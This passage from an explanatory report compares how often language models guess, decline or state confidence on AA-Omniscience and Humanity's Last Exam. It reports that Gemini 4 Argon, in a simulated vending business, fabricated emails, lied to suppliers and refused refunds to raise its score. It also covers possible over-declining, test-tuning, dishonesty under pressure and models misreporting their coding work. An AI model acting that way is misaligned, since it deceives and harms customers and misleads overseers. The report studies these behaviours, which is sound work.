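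A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank the older model first. The last row uses the formula Artificial Analysis adopted in October 2026 for its Intelligence Index, which weights accuracy at 10% and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%.

GPT-6 Astra is a closer rival to Argon. It had 63% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 51%, so for every 100 questions it gave twelve more right answers than Argon and about twelve more wrong ones. (Engadget gives Astra's hallucination rate as 54%, probably repeating the figure for GPT-6.1 Sol by mistake.) Both models have a net score of about 44. Astra is preferable if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good, and Argon is preferable if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

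Argon and Gemini 3 Pro answered essentially the same questions, because Argon's launch results came from the first version of AA-Omniscience, just before Artificial Analysis replaced it. The grader had changed from a Google model to an OpenAI one, which might shift scores by a few points but could hardly account for 34 wrong answers in a hundred.

Gemini 3 Pro's 88% is not comparable with Argon's 4% on version 1.1, because Argon's own rate fell from 15% to 4% between the two versions. Its wrong answers fell from about seven per hundred questions to two. Repairs to faulty questions may explain some of that drop. A model that answers only when it is nearly sure makes few real mistakes, so questions with a bad reference answer would make up a large part of its recorded errors. Different questions or reasoning settings could also have contributed.

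### Whether Argon declines too often

Some of Gemini 3 Pro's right answers must have been lucky guesses, so a model that stops guessing should answer slightly fewer questions correctly. If Argon and Gemini 3 Pro had the same factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro got 3 right and 34 wrong on the 37 extra questions it attempted, a success rate of 8%. Declining those questions would be sensible under almost any penalty for errors.

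But Argon probably knows more than Gemini 3 Pro. A better comparison is with Gemini 4 Carbon, a model of the same generation that leads the version 1.1 board of Artificial Analysis with a net score of 54. Its accuracy, c, follows from the net score and the hallucination rate of 11%:

c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54, so c ≈ 0.586

Argon's accuracy on this version is less certain. Argon is not in the top three on the leaderboard, where the third-highest net score is 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy can therefore be at most about 49%, which is consistent with the unconfirmed figure of 48%.

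Carbon gave about ten more right answers per hundred questions than Argon and only two or three more wrong ones. If the two models know the same facts, Argon declined questions it had about an 80% chance of getting right. Declining them would be better only if a wrong answer did at least four times as much harm as a right answer did good. A doctor checking a dose might want such a cautious model, but someone looking for a lead to check elsewhere probably wouldn't.

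This comparison is weak because it assumes that Argon and Carbon know the same amount. Google DeepMind's list of model cards doesn't include Carbon, so it is hard to tell how the two models differ, and Carbon may have learned more. Researchers could settle this by making Argon answer the questions it declines and counting how many it gets right. If it got only 8% right, it would be declining mostly questions it can't answer, whereas 50% would mean it was withholding many correct answers. The published questions would be enough for this test, since the average net score across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the published and private questions.

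Declining too many questions also lowers the hallucination rate, because the rate is the share of false answers among the questions the model didn't get right, and declined questions count among them. If Carbon declined ten of the questions it now gets right, its rate would fall from 11% to about 9% with the same number of false answers. Part of Argon's lead over Carbon on this measure could have the same cause.

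### Possible reasons for the fall

Google has explained little about how it reduced guessing. According to Mowshowitz, the safety report describes Google's safeguards only vaguely, to protect trade secrets. He says the training methods, which include filtered data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, sound standard. Any of these could teach a model to decline to answer rather than guess, but OpenAI and Anthropic use similar methods and have had much less consistent results.

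Gemini 3 Pro mostly ignored AA-Omniscience's instruction to admit ignorance instead of answering wrongly, and Argon may have become better at following it. If so, Argon would guess more often in ordinary conversations than on the test, because users rarely give that instruction. Running the test with and without the instruction would show how much it affects how often Argon guesses.

Another possible explanation is longer reasoning. Argon writes about 62,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task on the overall index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. The extra reasoning gives Argon more opportunity to detect a doubtful answer. But longer reasoning alone is probably not enough, since it didn't stop OpenAI's o3 from guessing.

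A less flattering explanation is that Google trained Argon to do well on tests. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware, two people suspected that engineers had raised test scores at the expense of the product. Employees complained mainly about uneven coding and unremarkable interface design, though Google disputes the coding criticism. A developer seeking the highest net score on AA-Omniscience would want the model to answer whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong. If the comparison with Carbon is fair, Argon declined questions it had a much better than even chance of getting right, which lowered its score. Training aimed at a low hallucination rate, or a deliberate decision to make the model cautious, would fit the results better.

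Other tests have done little to confirm the fall. Google's claim of a two-thirds reduction agrees with it, but Google did not name the test, so the claim may rest on the same kind of result rather than on separate evidence. Google also limited Argon at first to governments and trusted partners in its Fairwind Program, so most outside researchers could not test it. The share of wrong and declined answers on SimpleQA Verified would be a useful check because its questions come from different sources. Stated confidence, which testers measure on Humanity's Last Exam, would not settle the matter, because a model can decline the questions it would get wrong and still misjudge how likely its other answers are to be right.

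### Candour in a simulated business

Argon did much worse on honest dealing in Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, ran the test. *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Argon came third, behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, and that it fabricated confirmation emails, lied to suppliers, exploited errors in invoices and refused refunds for defective goods.

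In one published piece of reasoning, Argon decided to ignore a customer's request for a refund because paying it would reduce its balance and therefore its score. Argon had not misjudged what it knew, so this was not overconfidence, but it does limit what one can infer from the low hallucination rate. AA-Omniscience's instructions favour candour, while the Vending-Bench score has no deduction for lying. The findings are individual examples, so they don't show how often Argon lied or whether it lied more than the two models that finished ahead of it.

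## xAI's Grok and DeepSeek's models

In April 2026, five months before Gemini 4 Argon, Grok 4.20 had the lowest AA hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 17%. It was developed by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which by July was trading as SpaceXAI. Grok 4.20 answered fewer questions correctly than Grok 4 had in 2025. Later Grok models regained that accuracy, at first by guessing more again. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download and run its models, seems to have moved the other way. Its models guessed more from 2025 until October 2026, when the hallucination rate of one of them suddenly fell.

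### xAI's claims for Grok 4.1

xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. In the launch post, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company claims significantly fewer hallucinations and says it worked on factual errors in the later stages of training. It tested the model on a sample of real users' requests for information and on FActScore's biography questions. VentureBeat gives the results as a fall from 12.09% to 4.22% on the users' requests and from 9.89% to 2.97% on FActScore.

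For both results, xAI tested the quick version of Grok 4.1, which answers without reasoning first, and gave it web search. It compared this model with the quick version of Grok 4 Fast, not with Grok 4. So xAI showed that its quick model had become better at answering with search, but not that it had become more willing to admit ignorance.

The percentages also depend on how xAI averages. It calculates the share of claims with an error in each answer, then takes the mean over all answers. Suppose one answer has one false claim out of two and another has one out of 20. xAI's method averages 50% and 5% to get 27.5%, while pooling the claims would give 2 out of 22, or 9%. A mistake in a short answer therefore raises xAI's figure more than a mistake in a long one, and a developer that pools claims could report a much lower figure for the same answers.

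xAI left hallucination out of the safety tests it published the same day. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), two related measures got worse. On MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, dishonesty rose from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 46% without. In the other test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 gave in 7% of the time, and Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time with reasoning and 23% without. xAI writes that its training reduced both problems. That may be true relative to an earlier stage of Grok 4.1, but the company published only the comparison with Grok 4.

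According to VentureBeat, xAI also claimed that Grok 4.1 Fast, a version for developers, hallucinated half as often as Grok 4 Fast. An unconfirmed figure puts Grok 4.1 Fast's AA hallucination rate at 73%. If that figure is right, the rate did not halve on closed-book questions, because Grok 4 Fast's rate would have had to be 146%, above the maximum of 100%.

### Fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones

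Jackson and colleagues confirm the 17% hallucination rate for Grok 4.20. The other hallucination rates below are unconfirmed. The accuracies are also unconfirmed, except for Grok 4's, which follows from Gemini 3 Pro's reported 14-point lead over it. The last three columns are calculated.

| Model | AA hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
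| Grok 4 | 64% | about 40% | about 38% | about 22% | about 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | 27.5% | 12.3% | 60.2% | 15.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54% | 51.6% | 26.1% | 22.3% | 25.5 |
| Grok 4.7 (v1.1) | 20% | 42.7% | 11.5% | 45.8% | 31.2 |

The figures for Grok 4 are consistent with the first round of tests, in which Jackson and colleagues ranked it first for accuracy and third for net score. Its net score was slightly above zero.

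The Decoder reported a "non-hallucination rate" of 78% for the first build of Grok 4.20, a record at the time. This corresponds to an AA hallucination rate of 22%. A second build lowered the hallucination rate to 17%.

Compared with Grok 4, Grok 4.20 gave about 26 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and 12 fewer right ones. If the two models knew the same facts, Grok 4.20 lost roughly one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Google's Gemini 4 Argon lost far fewer right answers for each wrong one it avoided, giving up only three to avoid 34. In April, Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate but wasn't among the top three by net score, in which GPT-5.5 was third with 20.

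Grok 4.20 was better than chance at choosing which questions to decline, though. Grok 4 was right on about half of the questions it answered. Had it declined half of those at random, it would have had about 20 right answers and 19 wrong ones. Grok 4.20 answered about the same number and got 28 right and 12 wrong. It may also have stored fewer facts than Grok 4, in which case its caution lost it fewer than 12 right answers. xAI didn't publish the size of Grok 4.20, which would have been a rough guide to how many facts it could store.

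In July 2026, Grok 4.5 recovered all of the lost accuracy and exceeded Grok 4's by twelve points. Size can't explain the gain, because Grok 4.5 apparently has half as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Musk said Grok 4 had 3 trillion, while SpaceXAI describes the Grok 4.5 family as "1.5T-scale".

However, most of Grok 4.20's caution was gone in Grok 4.5. The newer model gave 24 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so Grok 4.20 remained the better choice where a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Grok 4.5 was still more careful than Grok 4, because it declined about as many questions even though there were fewer it didn't know the answer to (48 per hundred, compared with 60).

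Grok 4.7 appears to be the first Grok model with both a low hallucination rate and a fair amount of knowledge. It gave slightly more right answers than Grok 4 and less than a third as many wrong ones. Its results come from version 1.1 of the test, whose new questions may have helped. But the change of version lowered Argon's hallucination rate by only 11 points and Claude Fable 5.1's by about 3, so new questions alone are unlikely to explain a drop from 54% to 20%. On the same version, Gemini 4 Carbon gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Grok 4.7.

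### SpaceXAI's test of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes an internal test in which a grader looks for unsupported statements in answers to requests for information. The hallucination rates were 0.98% for Grok 4.5, 1.14% for GPT-5.5 and 3.35% for Claude Opus 4.8.

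SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of questions or say whether the rate counts answers or claims. Grok 4.5 leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.16 points. With independent samples, the company would need roughly 30,000 graded items per model to rule out chance as the cause of that lead.

The result appears in a section on answering with search tools, so it is poor evidence of how much a model guesses without them. SpaceXAI found three times as many hallucinations from Opus 4.8 as from GPT-5.5. AA-Omniscience ranks the two models in the opposite order, with hallucination rates of 39% for Opus 4.8 (unconfirmed) and 86% for GPT-5.5. A model can evidently be good at writing supported answers and still guess freely when it has no support. Despite its 0.98% in SpaceXAI's test, Grok 4.5 answered about a quarter of the AA-Omniscience questions incorrectly.

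A month later, Grok 4.6 did worse on the same internal test, with a rate of 1.7% in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The test probably hadn't changed, because the figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are the same as before, apart from rounding. Dishonesty also rose, from 0.67% to 1.90%, on a version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. SpaceXAI doesn't comment on either increase. The training it describes for Grok 4.6 concentrated on coding, engineering and office work, so the company may have paid less attention to factual errors.

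The July card also shows signs of haste. Its scores for DeepSearchQA, a test of multi-step web search, were probably copied by mistake from RelBench, an unrelated test about databases. The same scores, 40.7% for Opus 4.8 and 38.4% for Grok 4.5, appear for RelBench one page earlier. In August, SpaceXAI gave DeepSearchQA scores of 84.8% and 85.3% instead. The hallucination rates, printed just above the DeepSearchQA scores in July, were unchanged in August.

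SpaceXAI also tested whether Grok 4.5 reports its own coding work truthfully. FalseClaimBench, another internal test, compares a model's report of its work with the final state of the files. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was the most honest Claude model in Anthropic's test of coding summaries, but that doesn't contradict SpaceXAI's result, because Anthropic compared only Claude models and used transcripts of other models' failures. SpaceXAI's test is the only direct comparison here between the two companies' models. SpaceXAI left it out of the August card, so it is unclear whether Grok 4.6 kept the lead.

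### Why Grok 4.20 declined more often

xAI says more than most developers about what may have made Grok 4.20 cautious. As xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes it, a language model judged the severity of unwanted behaviour during training, and xAI lowered the reward accordingly. It applied this penalty both in exercises designed to provoke the behaviour and more broadly across other training tasks. The card names sycophancy and overconfidence as examples of harmful tendencies. It doesn't list exactly which ones xAI penalised, but overconfidence was probably among them.

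Such a penalty is close to the remedy that follows from Kalai and colleagues' argument, because it gives the model a reason to decline.

The penalty could also explain some of the lost accuracy. A judge without reference answers can detect that a reply is confident but may be unable to check whether the confidence is justified. It would then penalise some confident correct answers too, and the model would learn to hold back even when it had a good chance of being right. This is only a guess, because xAI doesn't say whether the judge had reference answers.

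A rival explanation, which could also apply to Argon, is that Grok 4.20 had become better at following AA-Omniscience's instruction to admit ignorance. There is some evidence for this in Grok's case. xAI reports that dishonesty on a modified version of MASK fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20, and suggests better instruction-following as a possible reason. Grok 4.20 also complied more often when system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) encouraged misuse, at 32% of the time compared with 16% for Grok 4.

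Both causes may have contributed. xAI's own measure of overconfidence, the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, doesn't show whether they did, because it is based on the confidence the model states. As with Argon, running AA-Omniscience without that instruction would be more informative.

Whatever the cause, the caution did not carry over to Grok 4.5, the first model of a new family. SpaceXAI describes the model's later training in a single sentence, which doesn't mention the penalty. The company may have dropped the penalty, or it may have had less effect on the new model. Developers may have to teach abstention again each time they start from a newly trained model, which would help explain why the rate went from 17% to 54% and back to 20% within about half a year.

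### DeepSeek's R1 and its May 2025 update

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, which had come out a month earlier. In Vectara's original summarization test of 1,000 articles, 3.9% of V3's summaries and 14.3% of R1's contained claims that the source article didn't confirm. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain R1's unsupported statements on Vectara's test. R1's reasoning training probably made it add more of its own material. The test counts any statement the article doesn't support, even a true one, so some of those additions may have been true.

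In May, DeepSeek updated the model as R1-0528. The release note, DeepSeek (2025), lists "Reduced hallucinations" without a figure. In a longer post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, DeepSeek claimed a reduction of about 45–50% in tasks such as rewriting and summarising, according to GDN Online and Verdict's *DeepSeek R1-0528 update enhances AI reasoning capabilities*.

If the same reduction applied to Vectara's test, R1-0528's hallucination rate would be 7% to 8%, still about twice V3's. DeepSeek would then have reversed only part of the increase that came with the move to reasoning. OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-5 with o3 had the same feature.

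The claim does not cover questions answered from memory, where the update may have made the model slightly worse. A copy of DeepSeek's results in CSDN's *DeepSeek 更新 DeepSeek-R1-0528,性能强劲直追OpenAI o3* shows accuracy on SimpleQA falling from 30.1% for R1 to 27.8% for R1-0528, or about 100 fewer right answers on the full set of 4,326 questions. These figures are unconfirmed, and without the number of wrong answers, the drop could mean that the model abstained more or that it got more wrong.

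The update did clearly improve the model's reasoning. DeepSeek's model description reports that accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 70% to 87.5%, while the average length of the model's reasoning nearly doubled. Longer reasoning helps with a mathematics problem because the model can work out the answer, but it can't work out a fact such as who won an award in 2010.

### More guessing in V4, and a sudden drop

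On AA-Omniscience, the unconfirmed AA hallucination rates for DeepSeek are 83% for R1, 94% for V4 Pro and 96.5% for the September 2026 build of V4.1 Flash. The R1 figure is probably for R1-0528, which Jackson and colleagues included in the first round and named among the most accurate open-weight models. It was not among the three most accurate models overall, so its accuracy was at most about 39%. At 39% accuracy, it would have answered 51% of all questions incorrectly, and that share would be higher if its accuracy was lower.

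DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026. When V4 Pro lacked the answer, it answered anyway 94% of the time, up from 83%. It did not necessarily give more wrong answers overall, because it may have known more. V4 also failed to abstain in a separate study of authorship.

The October build of V4.1 Flash has a rate of 66.8%, also unconfirmed. It declined or partly answered 33 of every hundred questions it didn't get right, compared with three or four for the September build. If the two builds were equally accurate, wrong answers fell by 31%. At 40% accuracy, for example, they would have fallen from 58 per hundred questions to 40.

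The reason for the drop is unclear. Artificial Analysis changed its questions in October, so the two builds may have been tested on different versions. That could explain some of the 30-point drop but probably not most of it, because the rates for Argon and Fable 5.1 changed much less. The company had already switched to its current grader in August. The two builds may also have been run with different reasoning settings.

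DeepSeek most likely changed the later stages of training, because a month leaves little time to train a new model from scratch. Google seems to have done something similar with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing the accuracy of both builds on the same version of the test would help show what changed. If accuracy stayed level, DeepSeek probably trained the model to decline questions it used to get wrong. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that V4.1 Flash also declines questions it used to get right, as Grok 4.20 seems to do.

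### What outside tests can attribute to training

xAI's work on Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek's on R1-0528 had a similar aim. Both companies reported fewer false statements in tasks where the model has text to work from, either search results or a document. AA-Omniscience gives it no such text, and there Grok 4.1 Fast and R1 still guessed on most of the questions they couldn't answer. That doesn't refute either company's claim, but it does suggest that better use of sources did little to teach either model when to decline.

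The evidence linking training to abstention is strongest for Grok 4.20. xAI described a training penalty that would discourage confident guessing, and the next outside test showed a large drop in guessing. This evidence is still circumstantial, because xAI changed other things at the same time and did not publish results for a version trained without the penalty. Outside figures also show a drop for V4.1 Flash, but they do not show what DeepSeek did to produce it.

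R1 and R1-0528 would be the easiest models for outsiders to study, because DeepSeek has published both. Researchers could run them on the same closed-book questions, with and without an instruction to admit ignorance, and count how often each model answers wrongly and how often it declines to answer. That would show whether training meant to make summaries more faithful also affected guessing.

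## Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

On Humanity's Last Exam, unlike on AA-Omniscience, models must state how confident they are in each answer. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, launched the exam in January 2025. GPT-5 stated lower confidence on it than OpenAI's 2024 models did. Google's models became far more accurate over the same period, but their stated confidence seems to have stayed about as high as before.

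### How the exam works

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the exam with 3,000 questions. In April 2025 the organisers settled on 2,500, after removing some faulty questions and some that a model could answer by searching the web. The *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes how they chose the questions. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, attracted partly by $500,000 in prizes. About 41% of the questions are mathematics, 14% include an image and 24% are multiple-choice. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

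Before any human reviewed a question, GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tried to answer it, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried questions without images. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed.

Each tested model must give an answer, an explanation and its confidence. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the reference answer and extracts the confidence. If it finds none, it is instructed to record 100%. A model that replies only "I don't know" is therefore scored as wrong with 100% confidence. The exam gives no credit for abstaining, and Scale ranks models by accuracy, although the organisers say calibration is also important.

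The organisers publish a root-mean-square calibration error for each model. Scale calls the high errors at launch strong evidence of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error isn't a proper measure of hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have an error of zero, and one that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would have an error of 100%. The error measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but not whether the model should have answered.

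### Why the first results look so bad

At launch, the models got under 10% of the questions right and mostly had calibration errors above 80%. This is partly because the organisers kept only questions that models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 50% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets half of them right. If the organisers keep only the 500 it failed, it will appear overconfident by 50 percentage points. In practice the gap would be slightly smaller, because models' answers vary between runs and they get some of the kept questions right the second time.

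The filtering did not use GPT-5 or other later models, so it did not select against their answers. Some of the fall in calibration error since 2024 would therefore have occurred even if newer models had been no better at judging their answers. Mean stated confidence is a fairer basis for comparison because the filter did not directly affect how sure models said they were. The organisers don't publish it, but the two figures they do publish limit what it could have been.

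### Separating confidence from accuracy

A root-mean-square gap is always at least as large as the average gap, so a model's mean confidence is at most its accuracy plus its calibration error. There is also a minimum. No gap can exceed 1, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. So if the model doesn't understate its chances in any group of answers, the average gap is at least the square of the error:

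accuracy + error² ≤ mean confidence ≤ accuracy + error

For GPT-5, which had 25.3% accuracy and an error of 50%, this gives a mean confidence between about 50% (25.3% + 25%) and 75% (25.3% + 50%).

The table shows this calculation for named models. Most figures come from the *Nature* paper. Those for GPT-5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 come from an encyclopedia article titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, which credits them to Scale. The Gemini 3 Pro figures come from a wiki, the AI Agent Knowledge Base, and are unconfirmed, though they match an entry on Scale's board. The DeepSeek models answered only the questions without images.

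| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 82–92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 77–91% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 50–75% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 56–81% |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | 75–88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8% | 75% | 64–83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 56–80% |
| **Google** | | | |
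| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% | 82–93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 57% | 70–95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 50% | 71–96% |
| **DeepSeek** | | | |
| R1 | 8.5% | 73% | 62–82% |
| R1-0528 | 14.0% | 78% | 75–92% |

If a model keeps stating the same confidence but gets more answers right, its calibration error falls. If the new right answers are spread evenly across confidence levels, the error falls by no more than accuracy rises. A larger fall suggests that the model also changed its stated confidence, or that it improved most on the answers it was most overconfident about.

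Google's entire improvement in calibration error could have come from higher accuracy. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by 41 points and calibration error fell by 38. A model that stated about 93% confidence on every question in 2024 and about 95% in 2026 would have produced nearly the same figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro also seems to abstain more than Gemini 3 Pro without stating lower confidence when it does answer. It guessed far less on AA-Omniscience, but its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was only 7 points lower, which its 8-point gain in accuracy could account for.

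GPT-5 stated lower confidence than OpenAI's older models. Its mean confidence was at most 75%, while o1's was at least 77% and GPT-4o's at least 82%. From o1 to GPT-5, accuracy rose by 17 points and calibration error fell by 33, so the accuracy gain readily explains only about half of that fall. GPT-5 was still badly overconfident, with a mean confidence at least twice its accuracy. GPT-5 Pro's accuracy was 6 points higher than GPT-5's, but its calibration error was only 1 point lower, so it probably stated higher confidence.

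GPT-5 may compare much less favourably with its direct predecessor, o3. In August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard listed a model with 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34%, the lowest error on the board at that time. The model was most likely o3, though this is unconfirmed. The *Nature* paper includes o3 in an analysis of reasoning length, and none of the other leading models in that analysis fits the result as well. If the model was o3, its mean stated confidence was between 32% and 54%, and GPT-5's was almost certainly higher.

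That would reverse the usual pattern, in which GPT-5 looked good because o3 was a weak baseline. It would also mean that o3 expressed doubt about its answers unusually often, even though it declined almost no questions on SimpleQA.

The mean stated confidence of Anthropic's models probably fell, but the ranges overlap, so the fall isn't proven. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, calibration error fell by 9 points while accuracy rose by less than 4, so the accuracy gain alone is unlikely to explain the drop in error. From Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, calibration error fell by 29 points and accuracy rose by 27, so the accuracy gain could explain nearly all of the drop.

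R1-0528, DeepSeek's update of R1, was more accurate than the original, which should have lowered its calibration error, but the error rose by 5 points. The update must have stated higher confidence on at least some of its wrong answers, and probably on its answers in general. DeepSeek claimed fewer hallucinations only in rewriting and summarising, so the exam doesn't contradict that claim, but any improvement on those tasks evidently didn't improve the model's calibration on the exam.

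### Two results at the top of the board

As of November 2026, the most accurate entry on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard scores 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39%. The next entry scores 46.5%, with a calibration error of 20%, the lowest on the board. It is unclear which models these are, so neither result is evidence for or against a particular developer.

The second model's accuracy is within a point of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its calibration error is less than half as large. Its mean confidence was between 51% and 67%, compared with at least 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model can therefore be much less overconfident on this exam without answering more questions correctly. The first model's accuracy was 8 points higher than the second's, but its calibration error was nearly twice as large. A user who wanted to know which answers to check might well prefer the second model despite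 its lower rank.

There is no confirmed calibration error figure for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon, so the exam can't yet show whether Astra's and Argon's large drops in guessing on AA-Omniscience came with better calibrated stated confidence.

### Wrong answer keys

If a question's reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and looks overconfident. An expert who answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would appear overconfident by the share of questions with wrong reference answers, which is disputed.

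FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025, using human experts and its own literature-search program. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

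Ríos blames the way the organisers selected questions, and a rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer, that would be 3,500 questions. The filter was meant to find questions too hard for models, but nearly all of these would pass it too, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. They would then make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to human reviewers.

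The organisers replied in the *Nature* paper. They had paid students from leading American universities to work through samples of 200 questions, and they estimate from the second sample that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. With a sample of that size, the true figure could easily be 10% or 20%. A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions gave about 18%. That would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. The organisers argue that the author and other reviewers should have a chance to respond, because one reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that settles the matter.

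The organisers also note that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. The first point is weak against FutureHouse's main number, which counts answers that published research contradicts, not answers it fails to confirm. The argument for using several reviewers is stronger and might explain much of the difference between 18% and 30%. Even by the organisers' lower estimate, hundreds of the exam's answers are doubtful.

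In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba measured how much such answers affect calibration. They had experts check all 2,500 questions, with help from leading models that attempted each question eight times. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which is not scored. The researchers then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs.

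| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 55% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56% | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56% | 46% |

The repairs lowered each model's calibration error by 7 to 10 percentage points, about as much as they raised its accuracy, as expected if the models' stated confidence stayed the same and only the scoring changed. By this measure, faulty questions account for an eighth to a fifth of the apparent overconfidence. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 still has a calibration error of 36% and Gemini 3 Pro has one of 49%.

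The effect is much larger on the questions whose wording or answer the researchers changed, where GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its error fell from 63% to 28%. One of these questions concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asked how often the second model accepts a draft if both models are the same. The original answer key gave a rate below 1, but the correct answer is exactly 1. Under that key, a model that answered 1 with 95% confidence would have been marked wrong and looked badly overconfident.

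For most models, the gain in accuracy on the full set is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. This implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had faulty wording or a faulty answer, which is closer to FutureHouse's estimate than to the organisers'. But Zhai and colleagues also used models to suggest repairs. Although experts made the final decisions, they may sometimes have deferred to a model that was confidently wrong, which would exaggerate the benefit of the repairs. The 689 uncertain questions have the opposite effect, because some of them probably still have uncorrected wrong answers.

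Faulty questions don't explain the differences between these models, since the repairs helped them all by similar amounts. Gemini 3 Pro was both more accurate and more overconfident than GPT-5.2 before and after the repairs. Opus 4.6 was 9 points more accurate than Opus 4.5 before the repairs, and its calibration error was 15 points lower. Afterwards, the differences were 8 and 14 points. The gain in accuracy alone would probably not have lowered the error that much, so this is fairly good evidence that calibration really improved between these two successive Claude models. These figures can't be added to the earlier table because Scale tested most models on the full exam, including images. Scale measured an error of 46% for Opus 4.6, compared with 40% here.

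If correcting the questions lowered the unidentified model's error by as much as it did for the others, that error would fall from 20% to between about 10% and 13%.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The organisers released two new versions of the exam in September 2026. HLE-Rolling is a copy that they keep correcting as experts report problems. They have also replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones they had held back. HLE-Diamond is a refined selection of 1,000 questions.

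Neither release has added calibration results so far. Scale's notice about HLE-Rolling doesn't mention calibration, and the HLE-Diamond ranking in Scale Labs' October 2026 overview lists only accuracy, with Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2%. Even the older leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error. The organisers may still be collecting stated confidence, since the exam's standard prompt includes a request for it. If so, publishing it for HLE-Diamond would be especially useful, because with cleaner questions there would be less doubt about whether the model or the answer key was wrong when a confident answer didn't match the key.

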